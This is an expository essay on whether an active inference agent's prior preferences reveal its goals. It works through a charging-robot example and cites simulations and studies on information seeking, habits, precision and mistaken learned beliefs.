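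Letting an agent observe its reward does not ensure that it learns to pursue that reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. They then paired it with a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent received its reward as an observation, so it had direct evidence that it was doing badly, but it kept following the partner as its losses mounted.

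Planning is not enough either if the agent has learned the objective it plans with. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of its reward. If that model is systematically biased, better predictions of what each action will do can make the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. An active inference agent could have the same problem if it learned C from examples. After months of successful charging at the right-hand end, the robot might learn to prefer being at that end. An inspector could discover this preference by reading the learned C, if its outcomes had meaningful labels, but not from the designer's intentions.

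An agent can also combine written and learned parts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best programs for Go and chess used a hand-written search together with learned heuristics. If a learned component in the robot proposed routes and the robot then scored them against C, C would govern only the choice among the proposals. If the component had learned always to propose the right-hand corridor, C would have no effect on which corridor the robot took. The opposite arrangement can help. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planning agents in which a separate estimator can reject badly generalised targets before the agent pursues them, though its estimate of whether the agent can reach a target may be wrong.

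When a learned policy chooses the actions, an inspector would do better to read the policy than the objective. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal and avoid lava, which both stayed in the same place throughout training. The agent's policy was a decision tree that a person could follow. Reading it showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, which the researchers could not have found by reading the reward function. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree. The case study calls this goal misgeneralisation, although by Shah and colleagues' definition, getting stuck looks more like incompetence than a wrong goal.

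Few neural networks are that easy to read, but the engineer who replaced the robot's planner still has the old planner. It can calculate the best score in any layout the engineer simulates, much as the exact calculation did for Abdel Sadek and colleagues' strongest adversary. With the charger on the left, the network's preferred route scores 2.2 nats worse than the planner's. The engineer could search for layouts with similarly large gaps and add them to the training data. The comparison would be only as good as the planner's model, and the engineer would have to include layouts where the charger has moved.

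## Information seeking and the strength of preferences

If an agent scores every action against its prior preferences, C, no separately trained goal can interfere, but an inspector still has to work out from C what the agent will pursue. Ranking the outcomes by probability and expecting the agent to pursue the highest one it can reach is not enough, because the agent also values information and the ranking does not show how much it would give up to get it.

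### A charger or a screen

Suppose the left corridor now leads to a charger that always works. The right corridor has no charger, only a screen showing whether a distant door is open, and the robot's model gives even odds that it is. The robot reads the screen with a second sensor, and C weights that sensor's readings equally. The robot can therefore choose "charging" for certain, or "not charging" for certain plus one bit of information, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds and equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

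If C assigns 0.6 to "charging" and 0.4 to "not charging", the charger has the higher pragmatic value by ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats. The screen's information is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the robot favours the screen. If C assigns 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is ln 9, or 2.197 nats, and the robot favours the charger. With a flat habit prior and γ at 1, it goes to the screen 57 per cent of the time in the first case and 18 per cent in the second, although C ranks "charging" above "not charging" in both. The favoured option changes where "charging" is exactly twice as probable as "not charging", because the gap then equals the value of the information. If the screen offered two bits, the change would come at a ratio of 4, and if it offered ten bits, at 1,024.

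An inspector can read the ratio from C, but how large it must be to determine the robot's choice depends on the options. At the original fork, going left raised the chance of charging by only a tenth, so the gap in pragmatic value was only a tenth of ln 9. The robot would favour the left corridor there only if "charging" were more than 1,024 times as probable as "not charging". A ratio of 9 to 1 is therefore far too small to keep the robot away from the new charger, although it is large enough to keep it away from the screen.

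A ranking would not be enough for an ordinary reward maximiser either, because it does not show whether the agent would take a certain second-best outcome over an even chance of the best one. But a reward maximiser making a single choice between certain outcomes always takes the better one, and multiplying all its rewards by ten changes none of its choices. Multiplying an active inference agent's log preferences by ten can change its choices. The ratio of 1.5 becomes about 58, and the robot that favoured the screen now favours the charger.

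### The weight on information

Wei gives this scale a symbol, λ, and multiplies each reward by it before turning the rewards into preferences. The pragmatic value is then λ times the expected reward, plus a constant that is the same for every policy. Dropping the constant and dividing the rest of the score by λ leaves the order of the policies unchanged, and gives a quantity for the agent to maximise:

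expected reward + (1/λ) × expected information gain

So information has a weight of 1/λ against reward. Let charging have a reward of 1 and not charging a reward of 0. Preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 then correspond to a λ of 0.405, and one bit is worth 1.71 units of reward, more than the charge itself. With 0.9 and 0.1, λ is 2.197 and a bit is worth only 0.32. As λ grows without limit, the agent's choices come to depend on reward alone. When it is low, Wei warns, the agent may be distracted from the task, though whether this happens depends on the environment. (Raising the policy precision γ does not shift the balance, because γ multiplies the pragmatic and epistemic values alike.)

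Wei's main result, however, is a point in favour of the information term, which can make up for some of the reward an agent loses by planning as though it would never learn anything more. Wei derives an upper bound on that loss, relative to an ideal planner that foresees what it will learn, both for the active inference agent and for a naive planner that is just as short-sighted but maximises expected reward alone. The bound for the active inference agent is lower than the naive planner's by

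(K + 1) × I / (1 − d)

Here I is the average information gain per step when the ideal planner is acting, and d is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. K limits how much more often the short-sighted planners may reach any combination of belief and action than the ideal planner does. (Wei writes C for K and γ for d, but neither has anything to do with preferences or policy precision.)

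The bound depends on several assumptions. The one about preferences is that, on average along the ideal planner's path, a new observation improves the expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the information still to be gained. Wei also assumes that the active inference agent's policy fits the ideal planner's behaviour at least as well as the naive one does, on a standard measure, and that every step yields at least 2 nats (nearly three bits) of information. The screen yields 0.693 nats once, so the theorem does not cover the robot. Wei calls the assumptions about behaviour conservative, and points out that in many environments there is soon little left to learn, after which the planners hardly differ. Because these are upper bounds on the loss, a smaller upper bound for the active inference agent does not prove that it loses less.

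The assumption about preferences makes C harder to interpret. A designer can seldom know the ideal planner's path in advance, so Wei suggests making the differences in reward sufficiently large. But then the numbers in C depend partly on how much there is to learn in the robot's surroundings. Two designers who cared equally about charging might write 0.7 for a robot in an empty warehouse and 0.99 for one in a building full of screens. An inspector could not tell from the 0.99 how much the designer cared about charging. Choosing λ is much like adding the extra dollar that *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* objected to in reward functions.

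### Preferences as a target

So far C has worked like a table of rewards with an information bonus on top. Rearranging the expected free energy shows that C also works as a target. The expected information gain of a policy equals the entropy, or uncertainty, of its predicted observations, minus the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Substituting this into G gives the risk and ambiguity form:

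G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + 𝔼[H(o|s)]

Q(o|π) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts under the policy π, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term, risk, measures how far the predictions are from C. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the state, s.

At the original fork, going left has a risk of 0.31 and an ambiguity of 0.67, because the old charger is unreliable in every state. Going right has a risk of 0.51 and no ambiguity. The totals are 0.98 and 0.51, as before. But the robot now seems to go right to avoid an unreliable charger, whereas before it seemed to do so to find out about the new one. Both explanations come from the same sum, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either as an account of the robot's goal.

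Risk is lowest when the predictions match C, even if another choice would make the best outcome certain. Suppose C gives "charging" 0.7 and "not charging" 0.3, and the robot must choose between a reliable charger that always works and a doubtful one that has a 0.7 probability of working and is otherwise permanently dead. Neither option has any ambiguity, because a charger's condition determines what the lamp will read. The reliable charger has a risk of ln(1/0.7), or 0.357. The doubtful one produces exactly the 70/30 mix in C, so its risk is 0, and the robot favours it. In the earlier form, the doubtful charger's pragmatic value is 0.254 nats worse, but trying it would yield 0.611 nats of information.

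Researchers call this distribution matching. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes C as a target distribution over states that the agent acts to maintain. If a designer wrote 0.7 to mean "charging is somewhat better", the robot would therefore treat a 30 per cent chance of failure as ideal.

Stronger preferences shrink this effect but don't remove it. With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, the reliable charger scores 0.105 and the 70/30 one 0.154, where lower is better, but a charger with a 90 per cent chance of working would beat them both with a score of 0. With a preference of 0.99, the reliable charger is only 0.01 nats worse than the best gamble, which would hardly affect the robot's choice. The effect also occurs only if a suitable gamble is available. If the robot already knows every observation that each action will produce,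 it has nothing to learn, so each policy's score is just −ln P(o), and in a choice one step ahead the order of the outcomes in C does determine which policy the robot favours.

### When an active inference agent maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues work out when such an agent will choose as an ideal reward maximiser would. They multiply the rewards by a number β, which plays the same role as λ. In the limit as β grows to infinity, C gives all its probability to the states with the highest reward, and the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, and the agent can observe states directly, it takes the one that leaves its future states most varied, which the paper describes as keeping options open.

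In the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, this guarantees the best choice only when the agent plans one step ahead. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors at random. The charger is on the left on one floor and the right on the other, and the robot can see which floor it is on when the doors open. A planner that took this observation into account would predict a certain charge from taking the lift. But a fixed sequence such as "take the lift, turn left" works only half the time, so a robot using the standard scheme would prefer a corridor charger that works six times out of ten.

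Sophisticated inference avoids this mistake. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) introduced this scheme, in which the agent works out what it would believe and do next after each likely result of an action. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it gives the best choice over any finite number of steps, again in the limit of unbounded β, if the agent already knows the rewards and the effects of its actions and infers states exactly. They note that the published version generally does not infer states exactly, but they still expect it to do far better than the standard scheme on most reward tasks.

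These proofs are only somewhat helpful for inferring an actual agent's goals, because they take the limit in which the weight on information vanishes, while designers work with finite numbers. Friston and colleagues call a difference of three nats, about 20 to 1, a strong preference. It is strong by the usual standards of statistics, but five bits of information, or about 3.5 nats, would still outweigh it.

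### What simulated rats do with a cue

Several groups have tested the balance between preference and information in the T-shaped maze, where a cue shows the rat which side the food is on. Friston and colleagues simulated three rats with the same preferences for 32 trials of two moves each. Reward had a log preference of 2 and punishment −2, so the rats expected reward about 55 times as strongly as punishment. After the first couple of trials, the food was always on the left. The rat that planned two moves ahead, using sophisticated inference, visited the cue until trial 16, when it began going straight to the food. The rat that planned one move ahead switched at trial 10. The third rat had no information term, so it found the cue and the starting point equally attractive. It sometimes stayed at the start, where it learned nothing and got no food, until chance visits to the cue had taught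 it where the food was.

Friston and colleagues then made the cue slightly unpleasant, by 1 nat. The two-move planner still went there, because it could foresee the food that would follow, and at trial 12 it began going straight for the food. The one-move planner never left the centre. Under the formula, the cue's information was worth at most 0.693 nats, because it could settle only one yes-or-no question, and that was too little to outweigh the unpleasantness. An inspector comparing the two rats' preferences would have found the same strong liking for food in both, even though one of them never went to get any.

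Agents that use expected free energy can seek information even when it is useless to them. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which the arm indicated by a cue gives a rat a reward with probability α, and the other arm does so with probability 1 − α. At α = 0.5, both arms give a reward half the time, so the cue still correctly identifies an arm but cannot improve the rat's chances. When the researchers scored all sixteen two-move plans, the agent that used expected free energy still preferred to go to the cue. Not every information-seeking agent has this preference. An agent that used a different objective, the constrained Bethe free energy, was indifferent to the useless cue but sought it out when it was useful.

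Van de Laar and colleagues also had their agents act in the maze, with ten runs for each combination of α and reward value. When both were high, the expected free energy agent went to the cue and then to the arm it indicated. When both were low, it went to the cue, returned to the start and got no reward. C ranks the reward first whenever its value is positive, so the order of preferences was the same in both cases. The comparison does not isolate the strength of the preference, however, because α changed too. The agent also did worse when α was close to 1. Entering an arm then reveals the reward's location as reliably as the cue does, but the agent cannot leave the arm afterwards, and in some runs it entered the wrong one first.

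To separate information from its later benefits, Wilson and colleagues used a smaller version of the maze, with cheese and a shock placed at random in the two upper arms. They limited the agent to planning one step ahead, so its calculation did not connect the cue with getting cheese later. The agent still went to the cue first, because doing so yielded one bit of information, while going to either arm would have yielded none. It then knew where the cheese was and went there on its next move.

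Even this behaviour depends on the sizes of the preferences. If cheese has a value of 3 and the shock −3, the arms average 0, the same as the cue, so the choice depends on the information. If the designer softened the shock to −1, an arm would be worth 1 on average, which is more than 0.693, and the one-step planner would gamble on an arm, even though cheese would still rank above the cue and the cue above the shock.

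### Whether the agent wants information for its own sake

A defender of C as a guide to the agent's goals could say that information is mostly a means to the preferred outcomes. Going to the cue is the best first move in most of these mazes. Da Costa and colleagues point out that exploring generally brings more reward in the long run than acting greedily on imperfect knowledge, and that people explore too, even when told to maximise reward. An agent with a poor model of its world may also need to explore to correct it.

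A simulation by Friston and colleagues shows how information seeking depends on the strength of preferences. They put a simulated rat in an eight-by-eight grid where some squares gave a mild shock. The rat did not know which squares these were and had no preference for any location. It visited nearly every square in 64 moves. A second rat, without the information term, returned to its starting square, which was safe, and stayed there. Someone who saw only a mild preference for avoiding shocks would have predicted the second rat's behaviour but been badly wrong about the first. When the researchers restored a preference for the centre of the grid, the rat with the information term explored only the parts that mattered for getting there. Within four visits of eight moves each, it had learned enough to take the shortest route.

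The argument that information is a means works better for some agents than others. For a short-sighted planner, the information term makes up for benefits it cannot foresee. An agent using sophisticated inference already foresees them, since it works out what it would do with each piece of information. Wei observes that such an agent would match the ideal planner exactly if it used pragmatic value alone, and that the information term breaks the match. The agent then counts useful information twice, once for what it will lead to and again for its own sake. Friston and colleagues do not regard this as a mistake. They write that expected free energy requires the agent to seek information "beyond what is necessary for solving a particular task", and they connect this with curiosity. If "goal" means whatever the agent minimises, then information is one of the agent's goals, even though it isn't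 in C.

The drive to seek information is, however, part of the formula for expected free energy, so anyone who knows that an agent uses this formula can predict that it will seek information before inspecting the model. Goals that a network learned in training usually can't be predicted this way. With A, B and the agent's current beliefs, an inspector can also calculate how much information each action is expected to provide. If a neural network estimates this gain, the estimate can be wrong. This is a good defence of the claim that the whole model explains the agent's actions, but it doesn't support the claim that C alone reveals the goal.

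Wilson and colleagues propose changing the formula so that the agent seeks information only about outcomes it has preferences over, meaning those it would like to obtain or avoid. They have not tested the idea, and its effect depends on how a designer implements it. If the agent counted any observation that helped it predict cheese, it would visit a useful cue and ignore the useless one at α = 0.5, as one would want. But Wilson and colleagues suggest calculating the information gain only over the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about, such as its reward readings. Taken literally, this would leave a one-step planner with no reason to visit even the useful cue, because the cue's arrow is not a reward reading. Neither version would make a difference at the original fork, because the robot learns about the new charger from the same lamp that C covers.

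The order of outcomes is also more reliable if the gaps in C are large enough for the robot's sensors. An observation cannot yield more information than the logarithm of the number of different readings the sensor could give, so if the robot's second sensor can distinguish n readings and C is indifferent between them, a single look is worth at most ln n. The robot will then favour a certain charge over any look, however informative, provided C makes "charging" more than n times as probable as "not charging". Preferences of 9 to 1 are enough for a screen with two messages, but a camera that can tell a thousand scenes apart would need odds of more than 1,000 to 1. These thresholds apply only to choices between a certain charge and a certain failure to charge. If the charger might fail, the odds have to be higher still.

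## Habits and precision parameters

Two robots with the same preferences and beliefs can usually take different corridors if they differ in habit or precision, even when the gaps between the preference values in C are large.

Suppose the left corridor has a charger that always works, the right corridor is empty, and both robots know this. C gives "charging" 0.88 and "not charging" 0.12, so going left is better by 2 nats. With two policies, and before the robot has moved, the choice rule reduces to a sum:

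ln[Q(left) / Q(right)] = ln[E(left) / E(right)] + 2γ

| Habit prior for left and right | γ | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

The habit for going right contributes −2.94 to the sum. At γ = 1, expected free energy contributes only +2, so the robot usually drives down the empty corridor. It favours the charger only when γ is above 1.47. With a flat habit prior, γ affects only how often the robot takes the better corridor, but with a strong habit it can also affect which corridor the robot favours.

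### How an agent acquires a habit

In Friston and colleagues' *Active inference and learning*, an agent learns habits by counting how often it has followed each policy, and these counts determine E. Suppose a robot starts with a count of 1 for each corridor, and the only charger is on the right. After 18 trips to the right, the counts are 19 for right and 1 for left. If the robot divides each count by the total to get probabilities, it has the habit in the table. Someone then moves the charger to the left, and the robot learns of the move. Its C and its beliefs about the chargers are now the same as a new robot's, but it goes left only 28 per cent of the time.

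The starting counts determine how quickly the habit forms. If the robot had started with a count of 4 for each corridor, it would have needed 72 trips to form the same habit. The counts don't record why the robot made a trip, so a trip made to gather information adds as much to the habit as one made to charge.

The simulated rats in the T-shaped maze have a more elaborate kind of habit. Each rat chooses among eleven policies. Ten are fixed sequences of moves, and the eleventh is the habit, a rule about which state follows which, regardless of time or context. The rat learns this rule by observing its own behaviour. When Friston and colleagues kept the food on one side for 64 trials, the habit became more probable until the rat used it routinely.

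The habit beats a fixed sequence that predicts the same moves because it explains the rat's observations better, which gives it an advantage in F. A rat at the cue after its first move almost certainly came from the centre, where it always starts. The habit's learned transitions reflect this, whereas under the fixed sequence, the rat could also have been at the cue already.

The rat formed a habit of visiting the cue and then going left while it still considered both sides equally likely to have food. It kept visiting the cue long after it had nothing left to learn there. Rats that could not form habits eventually went straight to the food. So a habit can keep an agent making a detour for information it no longer needs.

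Other models store habits differently. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* has the agent reuse a policy's old score once that score has stopped changing much. If C changed afterwards, the stored score would still reflect the old preferences. In *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), a neural network produces both habitual and goal-directed actions from an internal "intention", but the goal is an input only to the goal-directed intention. (A policy network that maps situations straight to actions is a habit in much the same sense.)

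### How precision changes

A designer can fix γ, as in the table, or let the agent infer it. Friston and colleagues have the agent update 1/γ after each observation, so γ can change within a single trial. The agent averages the expected free energy of its policies twice, first weighting them by probabilities based only on habit and expected free energy, then by probabilities that also take account of its observations through F. γ rises if the second average is lower, which means the observations have shifted probability towards policies with lower expected free energy, and falls if the second average is higher.

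Precision also tends to increase as the agent becomes more certain of its situation, according to *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*. An experienced agent can therefore behave very regularly without any habit. Experience can strengthen both sides of the sum, since repetition strengthens the habit and certainty gives expected free energy more weight. An inspector who knows only that a robot has made the same trip for months can't tell which has grown more.

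The agent may not raise γ when it needs to overcome a habit. Proietti, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and cognitive control*, simulated a driver on a familiar route who meets unexpected challenges. A standard active inference agent could form a useful habit while conditions were stable, but it generally failed to return to deliberation when conditions changed. The researchers therefore added a higher level that monitors how the lower level updates its beliefs and that controls the precision that gives deliberation priority over habit. Raising γ from 1 to 2 would be enough to make the robot usually go to the charger.

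### Devaluing the outcome

An observer often cannot tell from an action alone whether it serves a current goal. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from goal-directed control, habit or both. Psychologists commonly separate the two by outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a food, then make the food less desirable, for example by making the animal ill or letting it eat too much, and watch whether the animal keeps working for the food.

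*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) explains that goal-directed control keeps behaviour appropriate to what the individual currently wants. Devaluation has therefore become the classic test of this control. An animal that works because it wants the food should stop when it no longer wants it. Experimenters look at what the animal does immediately after the devaluation, because an animal with time to sample the spoiled food might simply learn from the bad experience.

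Moving the food is a less useful test of habit than devaluing it, because an animal might go to the old place out of a mistaken belief. When Friston and colleagues moved the food to the other arm after 32 simulated trials, a rat that could not form habits still expected it in the old place and went to the wrong arm four times before it returned to checking the cue. Devaluation doesn't change beliefs about where the food is, so a mistake about location can't explain why the animal persists.

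The robot with no habit goes left 88 per cent of the time, and a robot with a habit prior of 0.95 for going left does so 99 per cent of the time, so both appear to have charging as their goal. If an engineer devalues charging by swapping the two numbers in C, the first robot goes left 12 per cent of the time, but the second still does so 72 per cent of the time.

Friston and colleagues devalued the food by changing the simulated rat's preferences so that it preferred the neutral outcome. When they did this at trial 48, after the habit had formed, the rat kept behaving as before, and each repetition strengthened the habit. When they did it at trial 16, the rat changed its behaviour at once, before it had sampled the devalued food, and then formed a habit that suited its new preferences. After the late devaluation, anyone predicting the rat's behaviour from its preferences would have been wrong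 for the rest of the simulation.

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* reports a similar pattern in simulated agents that had learned to leave by one exit. When the researchers switched the goal to the other exit, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of prior training changed their behaviour considerably. Agents trained for longer, up to 320,000 steps, behaved more habitually.

When a robot learns a habit by counting, the timing of a change in preferences can determine whether its behavior changes. Suppose the robot starts with a count of 1 for each corridor and always takes the more probable one, which is the left while it prefers charging. If the engineer swaps the preferences after six trips, the habit favors left by ln 7, or 1.95 nats, and the new preferences narrowly outweigh it. After seven trips, the habit favors left by ln 8, or 2.08 nats, so the robot goes left again,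 which adds to the count, and it keeps going left from then on. With γ at 2, the habit would need 54 trips instead of seven to outweigh the new preferences. A robot that sampled its corridor according to the probabilities would still sometimes go right, and those trips would gradually weaken the habit.

### Precision and preference in people

Computational psychiatry fits models like these to people's choices to find out what differs between patients and healthy volunteers. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, proposed that addictive behaviour might come from sound inference in an unusual model. In their game, a player can accept a small offer of between 9 and 35 pence or wait for 80 pence and risk getting nothing. They simulated 256 games at each of three prior precisions (4, 8 and 16). The lower the precision, the more erratically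 the player behaved and the sooner it tended to accept the small offer.

Low precision could make the simulated player impatient, but someone who saw only the choices might have concluded that the player cared less about the 80 pence. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also got the player to accept early, without altering precision, by making it believe that the small offer would probably disappear. They hypothesised that low precision might account for impulsiveness in addiction, and the pessimistic belief for some behaviour in obsessive compulsive disorder, but they had not fitted the model to any patients.

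Smith, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder*, did fit such a model to patients. They followed 83 people with substance use disorders and 48 healthy controls for a year. At the start and end of the year, each person played 20 games. Each game had 16 choices among three options, and players had to learn how likely each option was to win. The model estimated how much each person valued a win (an entry in C) and their "action precision", which works much like γ in single-step choices.

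| Average fitted value | Substance users, start | Controls, start | Substance users, one year | Controls, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a win | 4.25 | 4.30 | 4.71 | 4.50 |
| Action precision | 2.20 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Learning rate after losses | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

At the start, the groups valued winning almost equally, but the substance users acted less consistently on what they valued. One would expect this if the groups differed in precision but not in preferences. The effect is small, though. If one option were half a nat better than a single alternative, someone with a precision of 2.57 would choose it 78 per cent of the time, and someone with a precision of 2.20 would choose it 75 per cent of the time.

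The difference in precision between the groups is also not very secure. A conventional analysis found it across both sessions, but Smith and colleagues' Bayesian analysis did not support a lasting difference. Substance users did continue to learn more slowly from losses, but this concerns how people update their beliefs. The model predicted 63 per cent of people's choices at the one-year session, against 33 per cent by chance, so it left a good deal of behaviour unexplained.

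Hakimi, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms of Learning and Forgetting Differentiate Affective and Substance Use Disorders*, reanalysed the larger starting group of 147 substance users and 54 controls. Their best model let the randomness of people's choices rise after unexpected losses and fall after wins. The differences they report were that substance users forgot what they had learned more quickly than controls and learned more slowly from losses. Whether substance users' precision appears altered therefore depends on which other parameters the model includes.

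Preferences can also change. *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Mehta, Hakimi et al., 2025) describes a task in which people can earn points by risking an unpleasant picture and sound. The model estimates both how uncertain people are about the best choice, which acts as the opposite of precision, and how many points would make up for the unpleasantness. Earlier work from the same research programme, with 478 people, found that patients with depression or anxiety and patients with substance use disorders were more uncertain than healthy people and also less averse to the unpleasant material, and an explanation based only on precision would miss the second difference.

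### Reading the habit and the precision

A defender of transparency can reply that E and γ are also explicit. This supports the modest claim that the whole model explains what the agent does. An auditor with all the arrays could have predicted every row of the robot's table, and one who also knew the counting rule could have warned the engineer against the seventh trip.

But the auditor has to keep the reading up to date. An audit on the day the robot left the factory would have found a flat habit prior and, quite correctly, reported no habit. After 18 trips the report would be badly out of date, even if nobody had edited anything. The auditor needs either the current counts or the starting counts, the learning rule and a full record of what the robot has done. Where the agent infers its own precision, the auditor also needs its recent observations. (Behaviour alone is a poor substitute,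 because a higher γ and stronger preferences can produce the same choices.)

The auditor must also know where the model represents habits and precision. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* places habits in the lower levels of a hierarchy and goals in the higher ones, and the balance between them depends on the precision of the prediction errors at each level. An auditor who looked for a single habit array and a single γ would miss this structure. In Proietti and colleagues' agent, the auditor would also have to understand the higher level, because it can suspend a habit that the lower level would otherwise follow.

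A designer can avoid most of this by fixing γ and turning habit learning off. The agent would then respond to devaluation at once, but it would need more processing time, since Friston and colleagues' simulated rats took less once they had formed a habit. The extra time may matter little for a robot with two corridors but would matter more with thousands of possible routes.

### Whether a habit can be a goal

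The robot's habit of going left doesn't seem to be a goal, because it repeats a movement rather than steering the robot towards a particular outcome. If someone turned the robot around at the fork, the same habit would take it down the other corridor.

People have habits like this too. In the Stroop task, people see a colour's name printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour, suppressing an automatic tendency to read the word. It would be strange to say that someone who says the word by mistake had the goal of reading it. Maramotti, Parr and colleagues (2026) modelled this task in *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference*, with twenty healthy young adults who either tried as hard as they could or stayed as relaxed as possible.

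The rats are a harder case because their habitual action depends on the state they are in. In another simulation, Friston and colleagues had the food change sides at random. After about 16 trials, the rat acquired a habit of visiting the cue and then going to whichever arm it indicated. This habit gets the rat to the food on either side, so food meets the definition of an effective goal, at least within the maze where the rat has practised.

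They did not devalue the food in that version. If they had, and the habit had persisted as it did when the food stayed on one side, the rat would have kept checking the cue and finding the food, even though C now favoured something else. Some people would still not call the food its goal, because the rat would no longer prefer it. But an inspector would better predict where the rat would go next by treating the food as its goal.

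## Learned beliefs about actions and observations

An agent without habits can still move away from what it prefers if it is wrong about how to get there. It applies C only to the observations it predicts from its beliefs about observations (A) and about its actions (B). Suppose a reliable charger is on the left and a bare wall is on the right, but the robot's B swaps the effects of its two actions. If C is 0.9 for "charging" and 0.1 for "not charging", the habit prior is flat and γ is 1, the robot drives to the wall nine times out of ten. A robot with a correct B and the two numbers in C swapped would do the same.

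The robots differ in what they do next because the first did not expect the wall and can learn from it, while the second got the outcome that C favours. An agent can learn A and B by starting with a small imagined count for each result and adding to it as results occur, much as it learns a habit by counting trips. This should correct mistaken beliefs over time, but they may persist because the agent uses them to choose the actions that determine what evidence it gets.

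### One early failure

The chargers in both corridors now fail at random. The right one works 90% of the time and the left one 60%, but the robot doesn't know this. It starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure for each, so it estimates that both work half the time. It tries the right charger first, and it fails. Counting the imagined outcomes, that charger now has one success and two failures, so the robot lowers its estimate to 1/3.

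If the robot has no information term and always takes the policy with the best score, it goes left next. It will return to the right only if its estimate for the left charger falls below 1/3, for example because that charger fails on its first two tries. There is about a 79 per cent chance that the estimate never falls that low. Strengthening the preference for charging, even to a million to one, would not help, because the corridor with the higher estimate has the higher pragmatic value whenever C favours charging at all. A robot that drew its policy at random, with γ at 1 and C at 0.9 and 0.1, would do better, because it would have a 41 per cent chance of trying the right corridor again on its next trip.

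Adding the information term, the usual remedy, may be too weak. Trying the right charger once more would yield an expected 0.137 nats of information about its reliability, much less than the ln 2 at the original fork, because a single try reveals little about a success rate. As the robot keeps going left, its estimate for the left charger settles near 0.6 and it has almost nothing more to learn there. The left corridor's pragmatic advantage is then (0.6 − 0.333) × ln 9, or 0.59 nats, which exceeds the 0.137 nats available on the right, so the robot stays on the left. The information term would bring it back to the right only if C made "charging" less than about 1.7 times as probable as "not charging".

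Simulated agents do get stuck in this way. In *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021), groups of 1,000 agents started with the same counts as the robot and chose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of paying out. Over long runs, the agents did best with weak preferences, which assigned a payout only about 1.2 times the probability of no payout. Even then, some became overconfident about the wrong option and stuck with it. Active inference did better on average than two standard algorithms at first, but because of these stuck agents it did worse in the long run. It generally did better than both when the chances changed from time to time.

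Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove how much weight on information would be enough. Their agent maximises β times the expected information gain, minus an expected penalty for undesirable outcomes. For each action, divide the expected penalty by the expected information gain. If β is never below the smallest of these ratios, the agent's average probability for false hypotheses falls to ε within

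(largest β used) × H / (g × ε)

steps. H is the agent's uncertainty at the start, measured as entropy. The gap g is the smallest amount, over the steps taken, by which the false hypotheses on average predict a larger penalty than the true one. If two hypotheses predict the same penalties, g can be zero and the guarantee disappears, so the theorem does not promise that an agent will correct beliefs that make no difference to its preferences.

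Although the theorem assumes a discrete set of hypotheses and the robot's chargers could have any reliability, its condition on β is easy to calculate for the robot. If a failure to charge has a penalty of 1, the smallest ratio is about 4.9, for the right corridor. C at 0.9 and 0.1 corresponds to a β of only 0.46. A β of 2 would be enough to send the robot back, so the condition is stricter than necessary here. The required β also rises as the agent runs out of things to learn, while a fixed C keeps β fixed. To keep the guarantee, a designer would have to keep adjusting the strength of the preferences to match how much the agent has left to learn. Li and colleagues also bound the agent's total loss, but the bound grows at each step by the largest possible mismatch between the written penalty and the true one, so it gives little reassurance if the designer wrote the wrong preferences.

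### Bad bootstraps

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, studied the same trap in a simulated bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. The bacterium can run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction, and it senses only whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. C favours facing up. The bacterium has to learn B, which describes how running and tumbling change what it senses next. A good strategy is to run when facing up the gradient and tumble when facing down.

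The researchers compared four kinds of agents during learning: one minimised expected free energy, one pursued only pragmatic value, one pursued only information, and one acted at random. They then tested each agent by placing it 400 units from the source, with learning turned off, and giving it 1,000 steps. All the agents used expected free energy during the test, so any difference between the groups came from what they had learned.

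After 4,000 steps of learning, 36 per cent of the agents that had pursued only pragmatic value failed to get at least 50 units closer to the source, while every agent of the other three kinds succeeded. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap", in which a wrong model leads to actions whose results never correct it. One of the failed agents believed that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing up the gradient, so it tumbled continually and never collected the evidence that running worked better.

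An inspector who read this agent's prior preferences (C) would have expected it to climb towards the source, but one who watched it might have decided that it liked tumbling. To see what was wrong, an inspector would have had to read its beliefs about the effects of its actions (B).

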